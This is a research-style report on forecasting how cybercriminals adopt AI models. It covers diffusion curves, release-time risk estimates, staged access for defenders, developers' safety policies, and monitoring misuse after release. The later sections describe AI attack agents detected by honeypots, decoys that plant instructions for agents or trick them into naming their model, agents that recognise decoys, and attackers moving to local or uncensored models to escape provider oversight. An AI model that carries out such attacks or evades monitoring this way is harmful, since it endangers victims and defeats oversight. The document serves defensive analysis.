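Even a loose upper limit on the number of potential adopters narrows the range of forecasts. Suppose police and security companies agree that no more than 2,000 threat actors could plausibly adopt an AI model. A curve with m = 2,000, p = 0.005 and q = 0.285 also gives 47 adopters at month 3, but 1,900 at month 24. The examples then range from 980 to 1,900 adopters at two years, instead of 980 to 4,300.

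Nobody has such a count of threat actors. The leaked WormGPT records, the ARTEX consoles and Anthropic's banned accounts each measure something else, and combining them would first require identifying which attackers appear in more than one source.

Data on older tools may give a better estimate of how many threat actors will eventually use a new AI model. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Baek and colleagues estimated the effective population in American regions where infections had already peaked, then used regions' characteristics to extend the estimates to places at an earlier stage of the epidemic. Their early forecasts were much more accurate than those from each region's own data. Researchers could similarly count how many threat actors eventually used each of several earlier AI models or attack tools, then use those totals to estimate the total for a new AI model with similar access,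 price and abilities. This would work less well for an AI model that can do something its predecessors could not.

The ceiling on the number of potential adopters, m, may also change over time. Vitanov and Ausloos list formulas in which m grows steadily, grows exponentially or approaches a limit. For a fixed AI model, m could rise because new people take up cybercrime or because better scaffolding makes the AI model useful to attackers who had ignored it. A bound set at release should therefore allow for later improvements in the tools around the AI model.

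### When attackers do not all influence each other

The Bass equation assumes that every threat actor is equally likely to influence every other. Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, describe this as an inherent limit of equations that track only population totals, because real contacts are uneven and change over time. Among cybercriminals, vetted forums, private channels and language barriers make contacts uneven.

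For given values of p and q, separation can only slow the expected spread. *Universal Bounds for Spreading on Networks* (Fibich and Levin, 2023) proves that expected adoption on any network is at or below the Bass curve, and that it is slowest when people are in isolated pairs, where each can learn from only one other person. In the example with 1,000 attackers, expected adoption is much slower in isolated pairs than on the Bass curve.

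| Month | Isolated pairs | Everyone connected (Bass) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39 | 47 |
| 12 | 187 | 565 |
| 24 | 360 | 982 |

The gap grows with the ratio of q to p, so the structure of the underground matters most for methods that spread mainly by word of mouth.

The adoption curve also becomes asymmetrical when each person has only a few contacts. Manshadi and Misra (2018), in *A Generalized Bass Model for Product Growth in Networks*, studied adoption through imitation alone on random networks where everyone has the same small number of contacts. Adoption is slower than on a fully connected network because an adopter's contacts are disproportionately people who have already adopted. With q = 0.30 a month and five contacts each, their equation gives 24.7 months for adoption to grow from 1% to 50% and another 18.7 months to reach 99%. On a fully connected network, each stage takes 15.3 months.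 An analyst who assumed a symmetrical curve would expect the second stage to take six months longer than it does.

Sharing a method on a public forum is closer to the fully connected case, since one post can reach thousands of readers at once, while passing it between trusted partners is closer to the sparse networks. Most AI misuse probably involves both kinds of sharing.

### Bursts of adoption

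The upper bound holds only if p and q stay at or below the values used to calculate it, and a new tool can suddenly raise both. *Attributing Hacks* (2016) describes one reason why attacks on websites change abruptly. Skilled hackers tend to keep an exploit to themselves while there are plenty of vulnerable sites. When few are left, they often sell or publish it, and less skilled attackers cause a second wave of infections.

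In the three-group example, a burst among the novices would make a forecast based on the first year's counts too low. Without a new tool, 24 of the 500 novices have adopted by month 12, 76 by month 18 and 190 by month 24. If somebody releases a free, easy tool at month 12 that raises their p from 0.001 to 0.02 and their q from 0.20 to 0.30, the number of adopters reaches 207 at month 18 and 419 at month 24. An analyst could not have predicted this increase from the first year's counts, because the tool had not yet been released.

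A forecast can include such events by changing p and q on a chosen date, or by giving a tool's release some probability each month and running the calculation many times. Both methods require the forecaster to judge how likely the release is and how much easier the tool will make the work. The release dates of ARTEX and HexStrike AI give some idea of how often widely used tools appear, but two cases are far too few to estimate a rate.

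Delays between learning and acting cause a milder version of the same problem. An attacker may read about an AI model in March, spend two months building something with it and attack in May. Vitanov and Ausloos describe how to spread such delays over a range of times. An analyst who ignores them will mistake slow preparation for weak imitation and miss a wave of attackers who are still preparing.

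### Exponential and logistic curves

On an exponential curve, the number of attackers grows by the same percentage every month. A logistic curve adds a ceiling. It is the Bass equation with p = 0, so all adoption comes from imitation. Both curves in the comparison below pass through the example's adopter counts at months 3 and 6, and the logistic curve has the correct ceiling of 1,000.

| Month | Exponential | Logistic | Bass |
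|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| 6 | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| 12 | 1,480 | 686 | 565 |
| 24 | 147,000 | 997 | 982 |

The exponential forecast exceeds the number of potential adopters within a year. It can still be reasonable for a few months ahead, and it doesn't require guessing a ceiling. The logistic forecast is much better, but it is 21% too high at month 12 because it treats early independent adopters as imitators and so overestimates how strongly attackers influence each other.

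A logistic curve also cannot start from zero, because somebody must already be using the AI model before others can imitate them. It therefore describes the spread from the first few users onwards but cannot explain the first-use lag. The Bass equation covers both the lag and the spread, which is the main reason to prefer it here. With only a few months of noisy data, though, all three may fit about equally well.

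### Fits to real attacks

No published study appears to have fitted the Bass equation, or any similar curve, to the number of attackers adopting an AI model. The closest work counts attacked organisations or reported incidents.

Ransbotham and Mitra (2013), in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, used alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. For each of 333 flaws, they followed the cumulative number of client firms that had seen an attack in 2006 and 2007, and fitted a logistic curve:

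N(t) = P / (1 + e^(−(Rt − D)))

P is the number of firms the attacks eventually reach, R sets the speed and D the delay. All three could vary with features of the flaw, such as how complex it was to exploit. Attacks spread about 12 days sooner when someone disclosed the flaw publicly right away, but they reached only slightly more firms. The fitted curves accounted for roughly 30% of the variation, so the data left out much of what determined the spread. P is not a ceiling on the number of attackers, because one attacker scanning the internet can reach hundreds of firms.

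A later study by the same researchers, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), is closer in aim because it describes its subject as a population of attackers adopting software flaws. However, the researchers again had to infer adoption from alerts at the firms under attack. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and left their total number about the same. In a summary for LSE Business Review, the researchers add that attacks on fully disclosed flaws ended sooner, as attackers moved on from methods that no longer worked. This supports including departures in the model and suggests that whatever speeds up adoption can also speed up departure.

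Older studies fitted curves that include both imitation and deterrence to incident reports. *The global diffusion of internet attack incidents* (Bagchi, Solis and Udo, 2005) found that such a curve explained reports to an American response centre from 1988 to 2001 better than a logistic or exponential curve. *An Empirical Study of Computer and Internet Security Breaches Using Sparse Data* (Bagchi and Udo, 2003) found that different types of attack grew in different ways, and that imitation rates were much higher than deterrence rates. But the internet was also growing enormously in those years. *Network Size, Deterrence Effects and Internet Attack Incident Growth* (Bagchi and Tang, 2004) found that a model described the attacks more realistically when it included the size of the network. Some of the apparent imitation in simpler models may therefore be growth in the number of targets.

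### Which data inform which number

Each number in the calculation needs its own kind of evidence.

| Number | Most useful evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| pm, independent adopters a month at the start | Dates of first misuse for many AI models | Late discovery makes it look too low, and AI models without known misuse are missing |
| q, imitation | Monthly counts of new misusers of one model version, and dated cases of attackers copying a tool | Better detection and new tools look like imitation |
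| m, the ceiling | Counts of active threat actors, and final totals for older tools | No reliable counts exist |
| x, departures | How long the same attacker keeps using a model version | A banned attacker may return under another name |
| Attempts per user | Providers' records and logs that attackers leave exposed | Private use of open-weight models is mostly invisible |
| Success rate | Investigations and attackers' own logs | Laboratory targets rarely fight back |

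First-use dates are the most plentiful of these, but a single date gives only a rough estimate of pm. Criminal misuse of Claude Code came to light about five months after its preview. If the misuse began then, pm would be about 0.2 a month, but the 95% range for an estimate from a single five-month wait runs from 0.005 to 0.74. Even the top of that range is far below the 10 a month in the worked example, which implies a first use within days. Either the example's rate is too high for a product like Claude Code, or attackers were using it for months before anyone noticed. Dates for many AI models would narrow the range, provided that researchers also included models with no known misuse.

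There is less evidence on q, and it varies widely depending on what is spreading. Hacking Team's Flash exploit spread among exploit kits within days, while Babuk's leaked ransomware code took more than a year. An AI model without a ready-made tool is probably closer to Babuk's code, since its users have to do more of the work themselves.

There is some direct evidence for the success rate, but only for particular attackers. The French-speaking operator in the Talos logs succeeded in 0.6% of his attempts, compared with 2% in the example, but he made thousands of attempts rather than four. An attempt can mean an automated request to a website or a month-long intrusion, so an analyst has to use the same definition when estimating the number of attempts and the share that succeed.

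For every AI model released so far, the ceiling m and the departure rate x are still guesses, and first-use dates cannot distinguish the effect of p from that of m. Running the calculation with several values of m and x and publishing the resulting range is therefore more honest than presenting the best-fitting curve as a forecast.

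## What spread over time means for risk estimates made at release

Before releasing a model, a developer has to estimate how much harm it might do, although no outside threat actor has used it yet. For cyber attacks, one method is to multiply four numbers:

expected harm per year = threat actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 1,000 threat actors each make 48 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected harm is then $48 million a year. Of these four inputs, the number of threat actors changes most as a model spreads, so the estimate depends heavily on the period it covers.

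### How analysts put an estimate together

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such estimates in six steps. They first chose nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario, they then set up the four numbers and split the chance of success into stages such as getting in, moving between machines and stealing data. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so the chances multiply. Four stages with chances of 80%, 50%, 60% and 50% give 12% overall. If AI raises one of the 50% stages to 75%, the total becomes 18%.

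The third step was to estimate a baseline for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help. The figures came from police and government agencies, security companies, news reports and case studies, and a specialist reviewed each scenario. Such data are sparse because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks.

Next, the researchers chose two benchmarks to represent a model's ability: Cybench, with 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. In the fifth step, experts estimated how each of the four numbers would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to produce a range of possible harm instead of a single figure.

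Human experts did the fifth step for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. Each gave up to 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five different security experts, and one human checked its answers for implausible values.

With the best AI of October 2025, expected harm rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. These two results are weak evidence of a real decrease, because the AI estimators often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the averages. None of the four numbers was consistently the main cause of the increases.

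In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts expected far more added harm than the AI estimators did, in some cases more than ten times as much. The two groups nearly agreed on probabilities but disagreed on quantities such as the number of attackers, where the AI estimates were up to 70% lower. The human experts also differed most among themselves on these quantities. The number of attackers, which changes most after release, is therefore also one of the hardest numbers to estimate beforehand. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

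### Where time drops out

In these estimates, the number of threat actors depends on a model's benchmark score, not on how long the model has been available. Murray and colleagues define the added risk as the difference AI makes once every threat actor in a scenario uses it fully and without safeguards. This definition describes a year after adoption is complete, which may be very different from the first year after release.

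The benchmark score at release also leaves out the gains that attackers later get from retries and better scaffolding, because it measures the hardest task a model can solve in a single attempt.

An analyst can account for gradual adoption by adding up the harm month by month, using the number of threat actors active in each month. The table does this for the main example in the previous section, in which 1,000 threat actors eventually adopt the model, each makes four attempts a month, 2% of attempts succeed, and nobody stops using the model.

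| Period after release | Successful attacks if all 1,000 start at once | Successful attacks if they follow the adoption curve |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 80 | 0.4 |
| First year | 960 | 190 |
| First two years | 1,920 | 1,009 |
| First three years | 2,880 | 1,964 |

At $50,000 per attack, accounting for gradual adoption lowers the first-year estimate from $48 million to $9.5 million, so an estimate that ignores it is about five times too high. Multiplying the first month's result by 12 gives a larger error in the opposite direction. It predicts about five successful attacks in the year, roughly one thirty-sixth of the number on the curve.

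### Choosing the period

A one-month estimate is useful for deciding whether defenders need patches ready on release day. A one-year estimate is easy to compare with other annual losses, but in this example it covers only a tenth of the harm in the first three years.

A risk estimate should cover at least the period during which the release decision is hard to reverse. For a hosted model, an estimate for the next six months or year may be enough if it is renewed regularly. For an open-weight model, the estimate should cover as long as attackers might find the model useful, though a forecast that long will be very uncertain.

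### Total and marginal risk

The 190 successful attacks in the first year include some that would have happened without the model, because the attackers had other tools. If the next best tool would have succeeded in 1.5% of attempts instead of 2%, three quarters of the attacks would have happened anyway. The model's marginal risk is the remaining quarter, or about 47 attacks.

Marginal risk also depends on when a substitute appears. If another developer releases an equally useful model after six months, which is within AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag, the first model adds no further risk from then on. Its marginal risk stays at about seven attacks, however long the period measured, although attackers using it could still carry out 1,964 attacks in three years.

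How fast marginal risk shrinks depends on who the attackers are. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a simple formula for how much an immediate release adds to a group's expected ability at time t:

added ability = q · e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and λ is the yearly rate at which its members would find a substitute if the developer withheld the model. Commey uses an illustrative rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers. At that rate, release adds 92% of q after one month, 39% after one year and 6% after three. Opportunistic attackers have few alternatives, so λ is close to zero and release adds almost all of q throughout. An analyst who considers only state groups and large gangs will therefore find that marginal risk soon fades, and will miss the lasting risk from opportunistic attackers.

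If every developer relies on marginal risk, each can truthfully say that its own model adds little to what the others already offer, while the total harm stays high. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. A release decision needs estimates of both the marginal risk, to judge what withholding the model would prevent, and the total risk, to judge how much defence is needed.

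### Why a quiet first month proves little

Suppose a developer thinks attackers are equally likely to ignore a model completely or to follow the example's curve. Suppose also that investigators notice one adopter in ten. On the curve, about 12 attackers adopt in the first month, and investigators have roughly a 31% chance of noticing none of them. If they notice none, the probability that attackers are following the curve falls from 50% to 24%, which is only limited reassurance.

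With a slower start, the first month provides almost no evidence. Claude Code's five-month lag before its first known misuse suggested about 0.2 independent adopters a month. At that rate, with the same imitation rate and ceiling, investigators would notice nobody in the first month 98% of the time, even if misuse was going to spread. The developer's 50% risk estimate would fall only to 49%. Yet this curve reaches 23 adopters after one year, 473 after two and 970 after three.

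### Reasons an estimate can be too high

There is also a good case that estimates made at release exaggerate the danger. Hughes and colleagues found very little successful use of AI for technical attacks up to mid-2026. That could mean that adoption is slow to start, or that few criminals will ever adopt AI for these attacks because most have little to gain. If only 100 threat actors ever adopt the model in the example, every figure on the curve falls by 90%.

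Attackers may also leave for a newer model before the older one has spread far, which lowers the estimate for the older one.

Defenders adapt too, but Murray and colleagues left this out because they expected attackers to adopt AI sooner. If better patching and detection halved the success rate after six months, the example's first-year total would fall from 190 attacks to about 110. The researchers also left out safeguards, reasoning that determined attackers can currently get round them. To account for safeguards, they suggest multiplying the estimate by the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. If that probability were 60%, the total would fall further, to about 65.

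These arguments are strongest for the model's first year and weaker for its whole life, because a free tool such as ARTEX can bring in people who previously saw no reason to use AI.

### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also choose when each side gets the model. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) treat this choice as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and can release the model to everyone, keep it from everyone, or give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker. The defender and attacker then compete over one to three newly found software flaws for up to 48 weekly rounds.

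The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the defender's patch. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. A better model raises the chance of completing a step in any given week. The researchers got these chances from a panel of AI-simulated experts, much as Murray and colleagues did. The two studies share an author, so they are not fully independent evidence.

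A step with a weekly chance κ of being completed takes 1/κ weeks on average. With the panel's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, the attacker needs an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks, to find a flaw and write an exploit. The other averages come from the same calculation, which leaves out exploits derived from patches.

| Who has which model | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
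|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Releasing the better model to both speeds up both, but widens the attacker's lead from about one and a half weeks to three. Early access for the defender reverses the order. (The attacker's lead isn't inevitable. With the panel's figures for the much older GPT-4o, the defender ships a patch after 35 weeks and the attacker has an exploit after 39.)

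For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start in the game is 24 weeks, which cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per round. When the researchers varied the panel's estimates at random, some head start was best in 80% to 95% of cases for each of the four model upgrades. The best length is much less certain. It drops to 12 weeks when there is one flaw instead of two, and it depends on the penalty for delay, which the researchers could not measure. They chose a value from the range where a limited head start is best.

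Anthropic similarly gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release. This shows that a capable defender can use the time well, though Firefox updates reach users much faster than patches reach most industrial equipment.

### Whom withholding delays

In that game the attacker has no other source of a better model until the head start ends. Commey concentrates on the possibility that the attacker finds one sooner. The developer can keep the model hosted, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with hardly any. This choice affects sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and a large, scattered population of defenders. While the developer restricts the model, sophisticated attackers and defenders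 each find substitutes at their own rate.

If attackers find substitutes for a restricted model faster than defenders do, the restriction can delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop. But releasing the model also helps opportunistic attackers and cannot be undone, so the possible delay to defenders is not enough on its own to decide whether to release it.

A head start protects anyone only if defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With deployment at yearly rate μ and a head start of τ years, the probability of this is:

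μ / (μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's illustrative values for how fast defenders deploy (μ = 2.5) and how fast attackers find substitutes (λ = 0.95), the 168 days from the other study would give defenders about a 58% chance of being protected in time. If defenders deploy slowly (μ = 0.5) and attackers find substitutes quickly (λ = 4), even a full year gives defenders only an 11% chance.

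With the illustrative values, early access for defenders was slightly better than publishing the weights with safeguards. Across 2,048 other combinations of values, publishing with safeguards was best in 44%, early access in 31%, hosting in 18% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, publishing with safeguards was best in 33% of combinations and hosting in 32%.

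Neither study includes gradual adoption among attackers. Landolt and colleagues assume a single attacker who uses the new model fully as soon as it is public. Commey tests delays of up to nine months before sophisticated attackers can use published weights, but assumes opportunistic misuse starts at full strength on the day of release. If attackers follow an adoption curve, defenders gain time after release. In the example, only 47 of the 1,000 threat actors have adopted the model after three months. This delay helps a small business that mass attackers might otherwise reach early, but does little for a target that the first skilled group chooses in the first week.

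### What the rules require after release

The idea that risk can grow while a model stays the same is well established in principle. Stelling and colleagues note that better scaffolding or new ways of attacking may require new safeguards even if a model's capabilities don't change. The versions of the companies' rules published between April and July 2026 only partly reflect this.

Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to have a safety framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company applies the code. OpenAI treats test results at release as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. It records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that judgement might no longer hold.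 If it has reasonable grounds to think the judgement has been materially undermined, it reassesses the risk and updates its report on the model.

For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is needed. It considers one unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. So if a model gained hundreds of new misusers in six months but its capabilities stayed the same, the routine check would not require an update. A serious incident or a material rise in risk from the model's use could still prompt one, but OpenAI does not say how many misusers would be enough.

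California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It requires large developers to publish a framework, and those that break their own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to Stelling and colleagues. OpenAI uses the same document to comply with this law and reviews the document at least once a year, but it ties the six-month check on individual models to the European rules.

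OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Misuse that spreads widely may never meet that definition. For example, 30,000 separate attacks that cost $50,000 each would cost $1.5 billion in total, but no single attack would come near the threshold.

Anthropic reassesses its models more often. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a risk report on all its publicly available models every three to six months. It issues extra analyses between reports when it has a significantly more capable model, not when misuse of an old one grows. If the industry's total risk is high and Anthropic defends a decision partly by how much its own models add to that risk, it has to compare its models with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its judgement. It also commits to acknowledging significant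 absolute risk even when its own contribution is small.

But the policy's table of dangerous capabilities has no entry for cyber attacks, which Anthropic covers in a separate framework written for the Californian law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent assessment of an earlier version of the policy, calls the risk reports valuable but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account.

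Google DeepMind updated its safety framework in April 2026. The company checks for dangerous capability levels throughout a model's life, according to *The Frontier Safety Framework*. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

All these rules give developers a reason to reassess a released model, mostly to check whether it has become more capable or its safeguards weaker. None of the published commitments described here requires a developer to forecast how many threat actors will use a model. Such a forecast could later be compared with actual use to see whether it was wrong.

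### An estimate that can be revised

A developer could publish several adoption curves at release, with the harm each implies. The invented curves below use the same four attempts a month, 2% success rate and $50,000 per success as before.

| Curve | m | p | q | Adopters, month 3 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 | Harm in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 300 | 0.002 | 0.20 | 2 | 7 | 28 | 167 | $4.6 million |
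| Middle | 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.30 | 14 | 49 | 268 | 934 | $35 million |
| Fast | 3,000 | 0.004 | 0.40 | 69 | 277 | 1,668 | 2,981 | $150 million |

The range is wide, but it gives a reviewer something definite to check. The first review should come early because, on the fast curve, a developer that waited six months would find 277 threat actors already using the model, and 1,668 at the next review six months later. Reviews after one, three and six months, and every six months after that, would leave more time to respond.

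The developer should also say in advance what would prompt an early review. If investigators notice one adopter in ten, they should have seen about five by month 6 on the middle curve and 28 on the fast one, so ten sightings before month 6 would be a reasonable trigger. On the middle curve, chance alone would cause a false alarm about 3% of the time if sightings were independent. In practice, false alarms would be somewhat more frequent because attackers copy one another.

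Some changes make faster adoption likely enough to justify revisiting a risk estimate before anyone observes it. Commey proposes reopening a release decision after the publication of new foreign weights, a material fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people have removed safeguards, or a failure to deploy promised defences. A review is also warranted when a free attack tool that works with the model becomes available, or when the model does much better on the original tests with new scaffolding.

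Each observation should change a particular part of the estimate. A free tool mainly raises p and q and may raise the ceiling, while better scaffolding raises the success rate. A new foreign model reduces marginal risk but may increase total risk. Keeping these changes separate prevents a developer from using a fall in marginal risk to offset a rise in the number of attackers.

A review after release can achieve less for an open-weight model, because the developer can only warn likely targets and help them patch. Before release, the developer therefore has to give more weight to the possibility that offensive uses will spread quickly.

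## How misuse can be monitored after release

Checking a forecast made at release requires finding out what attackers are doing with the model, but each observer sees only part of this activity. A provider can read the requests but may never learn who the victims were, while investigators who visit a victim often can't tell which model helped cause the damage.

| Source | Stage of spread it shows | Whom it misses | Usual delay | Who holds the data |
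|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | Testing and use of a hosted model, by version | Anyone running a private open-weight model | Days to detect, months to publish | The provider |
| Incident investigations | Attacks on real victims | Attackers whose victims notice or report nothing | Weeks to many months | Victims and the companies they hire |
| Forums and markets | Interest, sale of access, packaged tools | Skilled groups and quiet users | Hours for talk, months for honest accounts of use | Anyone on open forums, mainly security companies on vetted ones |
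| Public attack tools | What less skilled attackers could now do | Groups with private tools | Almost none for publication, unknown for use | The public |
| Decoy systems | Real attempts, including failures | Attackers who pick particular targets or recognise decoys | Seconds to record, weeks or months to publish | Whoever runs the decoys |
| Capability tests | What a model could do for an attacker | All attackers, since the tests observe none | Often available before release | Developers, government institutes and test companies |

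Publication often takes longer than detection. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign in mid-September 2025 and reported it in November. The study of banned accounts by Guru and colleagues appeared in June 2026, when its oldest cases were about 15 months old. Google's September 2026 report covered April to June, so even its newest cases were more than two months old.

Incident investigations also cover only a small share of attacks. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement. Many known incidents are not investigated thoroughly enough to establish whether AI was involved.

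That essay compares six sources, five of which are in the table. The sixth is defenders' use of AI to find flaws in their own systems. A model that finds hundreds of flaws for a defender could probably do the same for an attacker, but companies choose which results to publish. The essay proposes decoys built for AI agents as a new source, and several groups now run them.

### Decoys that recognise AI agents

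A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake system with no legitimate users, so almost anyone who interacts with it is suspect. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes an early attempt to detect AI agents among these visitors. The decoys accepted remote logins and contained messages to language models, hidden in the welcome text and in the output of ordinary commands. One message was an instruction to run an invented command before continuing. A conventional script would ignore it. A person could comply but would usually need several seconds to read and type, while the researchers' own test agents responded within about 1.7 seconds.

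Over about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents, or roughly one in a million. At least one of the eight responded so slowly that it was probably a person. The method could not detect attackers who had a chatbot write a script and ran it themselves, so the result is a baseline only for autonomous agents.

Newer models are better at ignoring planted instructions, and the instructions can reveal the decoy. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents decoys that withhold something the agent is seeking until it gives identifying information. One poses as a server that offers login keys for electrical substations through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. To get the keys, the agent has to name its model and write several plausible work records.

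Agents often gave false names, usually those of older, well-known models, before giving the true one. The researchers took the first properly formed name that was not on a list of common false answers, which identified the model in 89% of runs. When no usable name appeared, a classifier compared short sequences of letters in the agent's writing with samples from known models. Together, the two methods picked the right model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time.

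Other traps identify the program around the model, known as scaffolding. Some programs hide part of any password before the model reads it, so the agent later tries to log in with a shortened password. Programs also differ in how long they wait for a slow command. The researchers used such clues to pick the correct program out of four in 92% of runs. These were laboratory tests with known models, and real attackers will use other models.

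Even 90% accuracy is too low to reveal the early spread of one model. Suppose decoys record 1,000 agent sessions, of which ten use a newly released model. The classifier recognises nine of them. It also mislabels 99 of the other 990, and if those errors fall evenly across the 14 wrong labels, about seven sessions receive the new model's name. The classifier therefore reports about 16 sessions instead of ten. It would still report about seven if the new model were not being used.

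Decoys are now detecting capable AI agents outside the laboratory. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that connected to one of Amazon's decoy MCP servers. The agent tested the planted credentials within ten seconds, opened a second connection and then performed 94 actions without a syntax error. This is strong evidence of what one agent could do, but Amazon's account does not include a count of such agents.

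It is uncertain how long decoys will keep working. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that recognised 97% of common decoys when its prompt listed the warning signs, and 19% without the list. But the security company Horizon3.ai compared 21 models with 47 human testers and concluded in *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) that deception still works on AI attackers, though for different reasons than on people. In *Honeyval* (2026), decoys that used a language model to write their replies held most attacking agents for longer than decoys with fixed rules. The language-model decoys also usually cost less to run than the agents attacking them.

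### Will attackers disappear from view?

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that defenders will collect more data on AI attacks overall but lose sight of the most advanced ones. It forecasts that attackers will leave hosted models, move to private channels and use models that are better at hiding their traces.

Some attackers have already made the first of these moves. The operators of exploit_agent ran some of their models on their own machines, and the operator in Talos's logs switched to an uncensored model. But others steal credentials to try to reach hosted models. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoys planted with fake Amazon credentials. Over six days, one operator stole 53 of them and tried each on Amazon's hosted AI service within ten seconds of stealing it. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* describes a separate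 decoy from which visitors stole three credentials that somebody later used on a live Amazon account, in two cases to run AI models. Hosted models will probably keep attracting attackers for as long as they are clearly more capable than models attackers can run themselves, or cost the thief nothing.

An attacker who switches from Claude to a DeepSeek model hosted on a company's servers may still leave logs, but with that company, perhaps in another country. Private use can leave evidence too. Pasquini and colleagues mention a campaign in which investigators identified DeepSeek and an agent program called Hermes from files the attacker had left exposed.

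The prediction that attackers will move away from hosted models is therefore plausible for careful, skilled groups, but nobody has measured how fast this is happening. Provider logs can't be used to measure it because they cover only the attackers who still use hosted models. Researchers could estimate what share of attacks still involve hosted models by sampling attacks from decoy systems or incident investigations, regardless of which model was used.

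A fall in the share of threat actors that providers catch would be easy to miss if total misuse were growing. Suppose 80 of 100 threat actors use hosted models and providers catch half of those 80, or 40. Later, 160 of 400 threat actors use hosted models, and providers again catch half, or 80. The number caught has doubled, but the share of all threat actors caught has fallen from 40% to 20%.

### Correcting for late reports

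When misuse is growing, a report that arrives late is also too low. If cases grow at a steady rate and all reports are equally late:

current cases = reported cases × 2^(delay / doubling time)

If cases double every three months and reports arrive four months late, current activity is 2^(4/3), or about 2.5, times what the reports show. If cases are instead halving every three months, it is about 40%. A constant delay doesn't change the growth rate, so an analyst can estimate the doubling time from the late reports. Adjusting for the delay this way overestimates current activity once adoption slows near its ceiling.

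Using the average delay can also make the correction too large. If half the reports arrive after one month and half after seven, the average delay of four months implies that current activity is 2.5 times the reported figure. The true multiple is about two, because the quick reports reflect fairly recent activity.

If past cases show how long discovery usually takes, an analyst can correct each month's count separately. The figures below are invented and cover cases known at the end of November.

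| Month of misuse | Cases known so far | Share normally discovered by now | Estimated true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 38 | 95% | 40 |
| August | 40 | 80% | 50 |
| September | 38 | 60% | 63 |
| October | 28 | 35% | 80 |
| November | 10 | 10% | 100 |

The corrected figures double every three months, even though known cases have fallen sharply since August. The latest estimate, for November, is the least certain. It is based on ten known cases, so chance variation gives a range of roughly 50 to 180, even if investigators find exactly 10% of cases in the first month. If they have become faster and now find 20%, the true figure for November is about 50, and misuse may really have fallen.

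### More misuse or better detection?

A provider that improves its detector may find more misuse even if misuse has not grown. It can run the old detector on new logs to check for this, but attackers may have learned to avoid the old rules. Running both detectors on both periods is safer, if the provider has kept the logs.

| Detector | Misusers found, first quarter | Misusers found, second quarter | Growth |
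|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 120 | 20% |
| New | 150 | 180 | 20% |

In this example, a provider that published its results as they came in would report 100 and then 180, an increase of 80%. Misuse grew by only 20%, and the rest of the increase came from the new detector. If the old detector had shown no growth and the new one 20%, attackers would most likely have learned to get past the old rules.

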